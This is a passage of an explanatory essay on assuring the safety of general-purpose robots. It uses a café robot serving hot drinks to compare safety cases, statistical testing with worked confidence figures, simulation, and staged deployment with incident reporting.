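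For the café robot, one claim might be "The robot does not scald children". The maker could support it in steps:

- The robot puts hot drinks only on the high counter. The evidence is a test of the software that restricts where it can release a cup.
- No cup spills on the way. The evidence is 3,000 trips with a full cup in a busy café, during which nothing spilled on anyone.
- The robot recognises which drinks are hot. The evidence is a temperature sensor in the hand, with its failure rate.

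An assessor can question each step of the argument, for example by asking what happens if a child bumps into the robot on its way to the counter, or whether the 3,000 trips included a school holiday. UL 4600 also requires the maker to keep measuring whether its assumptions hold after release. If the safety case assumes that the robot carries a hot cup past a small child twice a day and the logs record 30 times, the maker has to revise the argument, even if no one has been burned.

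Supporters like safety cases because they don't require a complete list of tasks or a robot that behaves the same way every time. After an update, the maker can also trace which claims relied on the old version. If the first two steps above depend on the separate software and the movement controller, most of the case should still hold when the maker replaces the reasoning model.

Sceptics answer that the maker writes the safety case and so chooses which dangers to discuss. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Makers of robots that accept any instruction have far more room to make the same mistake. An assessor can check the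 evidence for each claim, but must think of a danger independently, such as peanut allergies, to notice that the safety case omits it.

### Statistical tests of learned behaviour

A tester can estimate how likely the robot is to behave in a given way instead of expecting it to do the same thing every time. In a good test, the tester fixes the model version and the number of trials beforehand, randomly varies the lighting, the position of the objects and the people nearby within a stated range, and reports the result with its uncertainty. The tester also records harm separately from success, so that a spilled cup next to a child dummy counts as more than an unfinished task.

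Testing for a particular hazard can be quite quick. If a tester stages 300 handovers in which a child dummy reaches for a hot cup, and the robot never lets go, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it lets go in fewer than one in 100 such situations. At 50 handovers a day, this takes six working days. Showing that it lets go in fewer than one in 10,000 takes 30,000 handovers, or about two and a half years of daily testing for each version.

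Supporters argue that statistical tests would at least stop people from quoting a success rate without the number of attempts. The tests would also help somewhat with checking updates, but small declines take many trials to detect. To detect reliably that a new version has dropped from 96% to 94% success, a tester needs about 1,900 trials of each version, which is more than 60 hours each at two minutes per trial. Changes in the rate of dangerous errors would take longer to detect, because those errors are much rarer than ordinary ones.

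Makers can run many more trials in simulation. Gasgoo reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon creates simulated training data from real scenes and analyses failed tasks. The same approach could produce tests quickly and without endangering anyone. But a simulator contains only what people or models put into it. If one family of models controls the robot, creates the test scenes and grades the results, a hazard it fails to detect could be missed at all three stages. People, preferably with experience of working in cafés, should therefore write part of the test.

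### Staged deployment with reporting

A maker can also release robots step by step, giving them more freedom at each stage if their record so far is good. The Mercedes-Benz trial, with one task in a factory, looks like an early stage. The café robot might next work during quiet hours with an employee beside it, then alone on a short list of tasks, and only later take open-ended requests from customers.

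A trial at a few staffed sites produces evidence from real places, which a test hall cannot do, and limits the damage from mistakes to those sites. It also helps the maker find hazards missing from its safety case. For example, an employee who sees a child reach for the teapot on the robot's tray can report it before anyone gets hurt.

Small early stages can't reveal rare harm, however. Ten robots working ten hours a day for 90 days log 9,000 hours. If they seriously injure nobody, the maker can conclude with 95% confidence only that serious injuries happen less than once in 3,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, working 10,000 hours a day, could still seriously injure about three people a day. The fleet should therefore grow in small steps, perhaps doubling or tripling each time, and the maker should also count near misses, because they are more common than injuries.

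Opponents also object that customers become test subjects, as the injured cyclist's lawyer argued in Jersey City. The objection is weaker in a café than on a sidewalk, because a café can put up a sign and customers can go elsewhere. It applies fully in streets and railway stations, so robots should come to those places last.

The scheme depends on honest reports, and companies have been reluctant to release their logs after accidents. A regulator could allow each expansion only with a complete record of contacts, near misses and refused instructions, checked against video from a random sample of days. Each entry would have to include the model version. If a robot in one café hands a child a hot drink, every robot running that version could do the same, and their owners need to know which ones to switch off.
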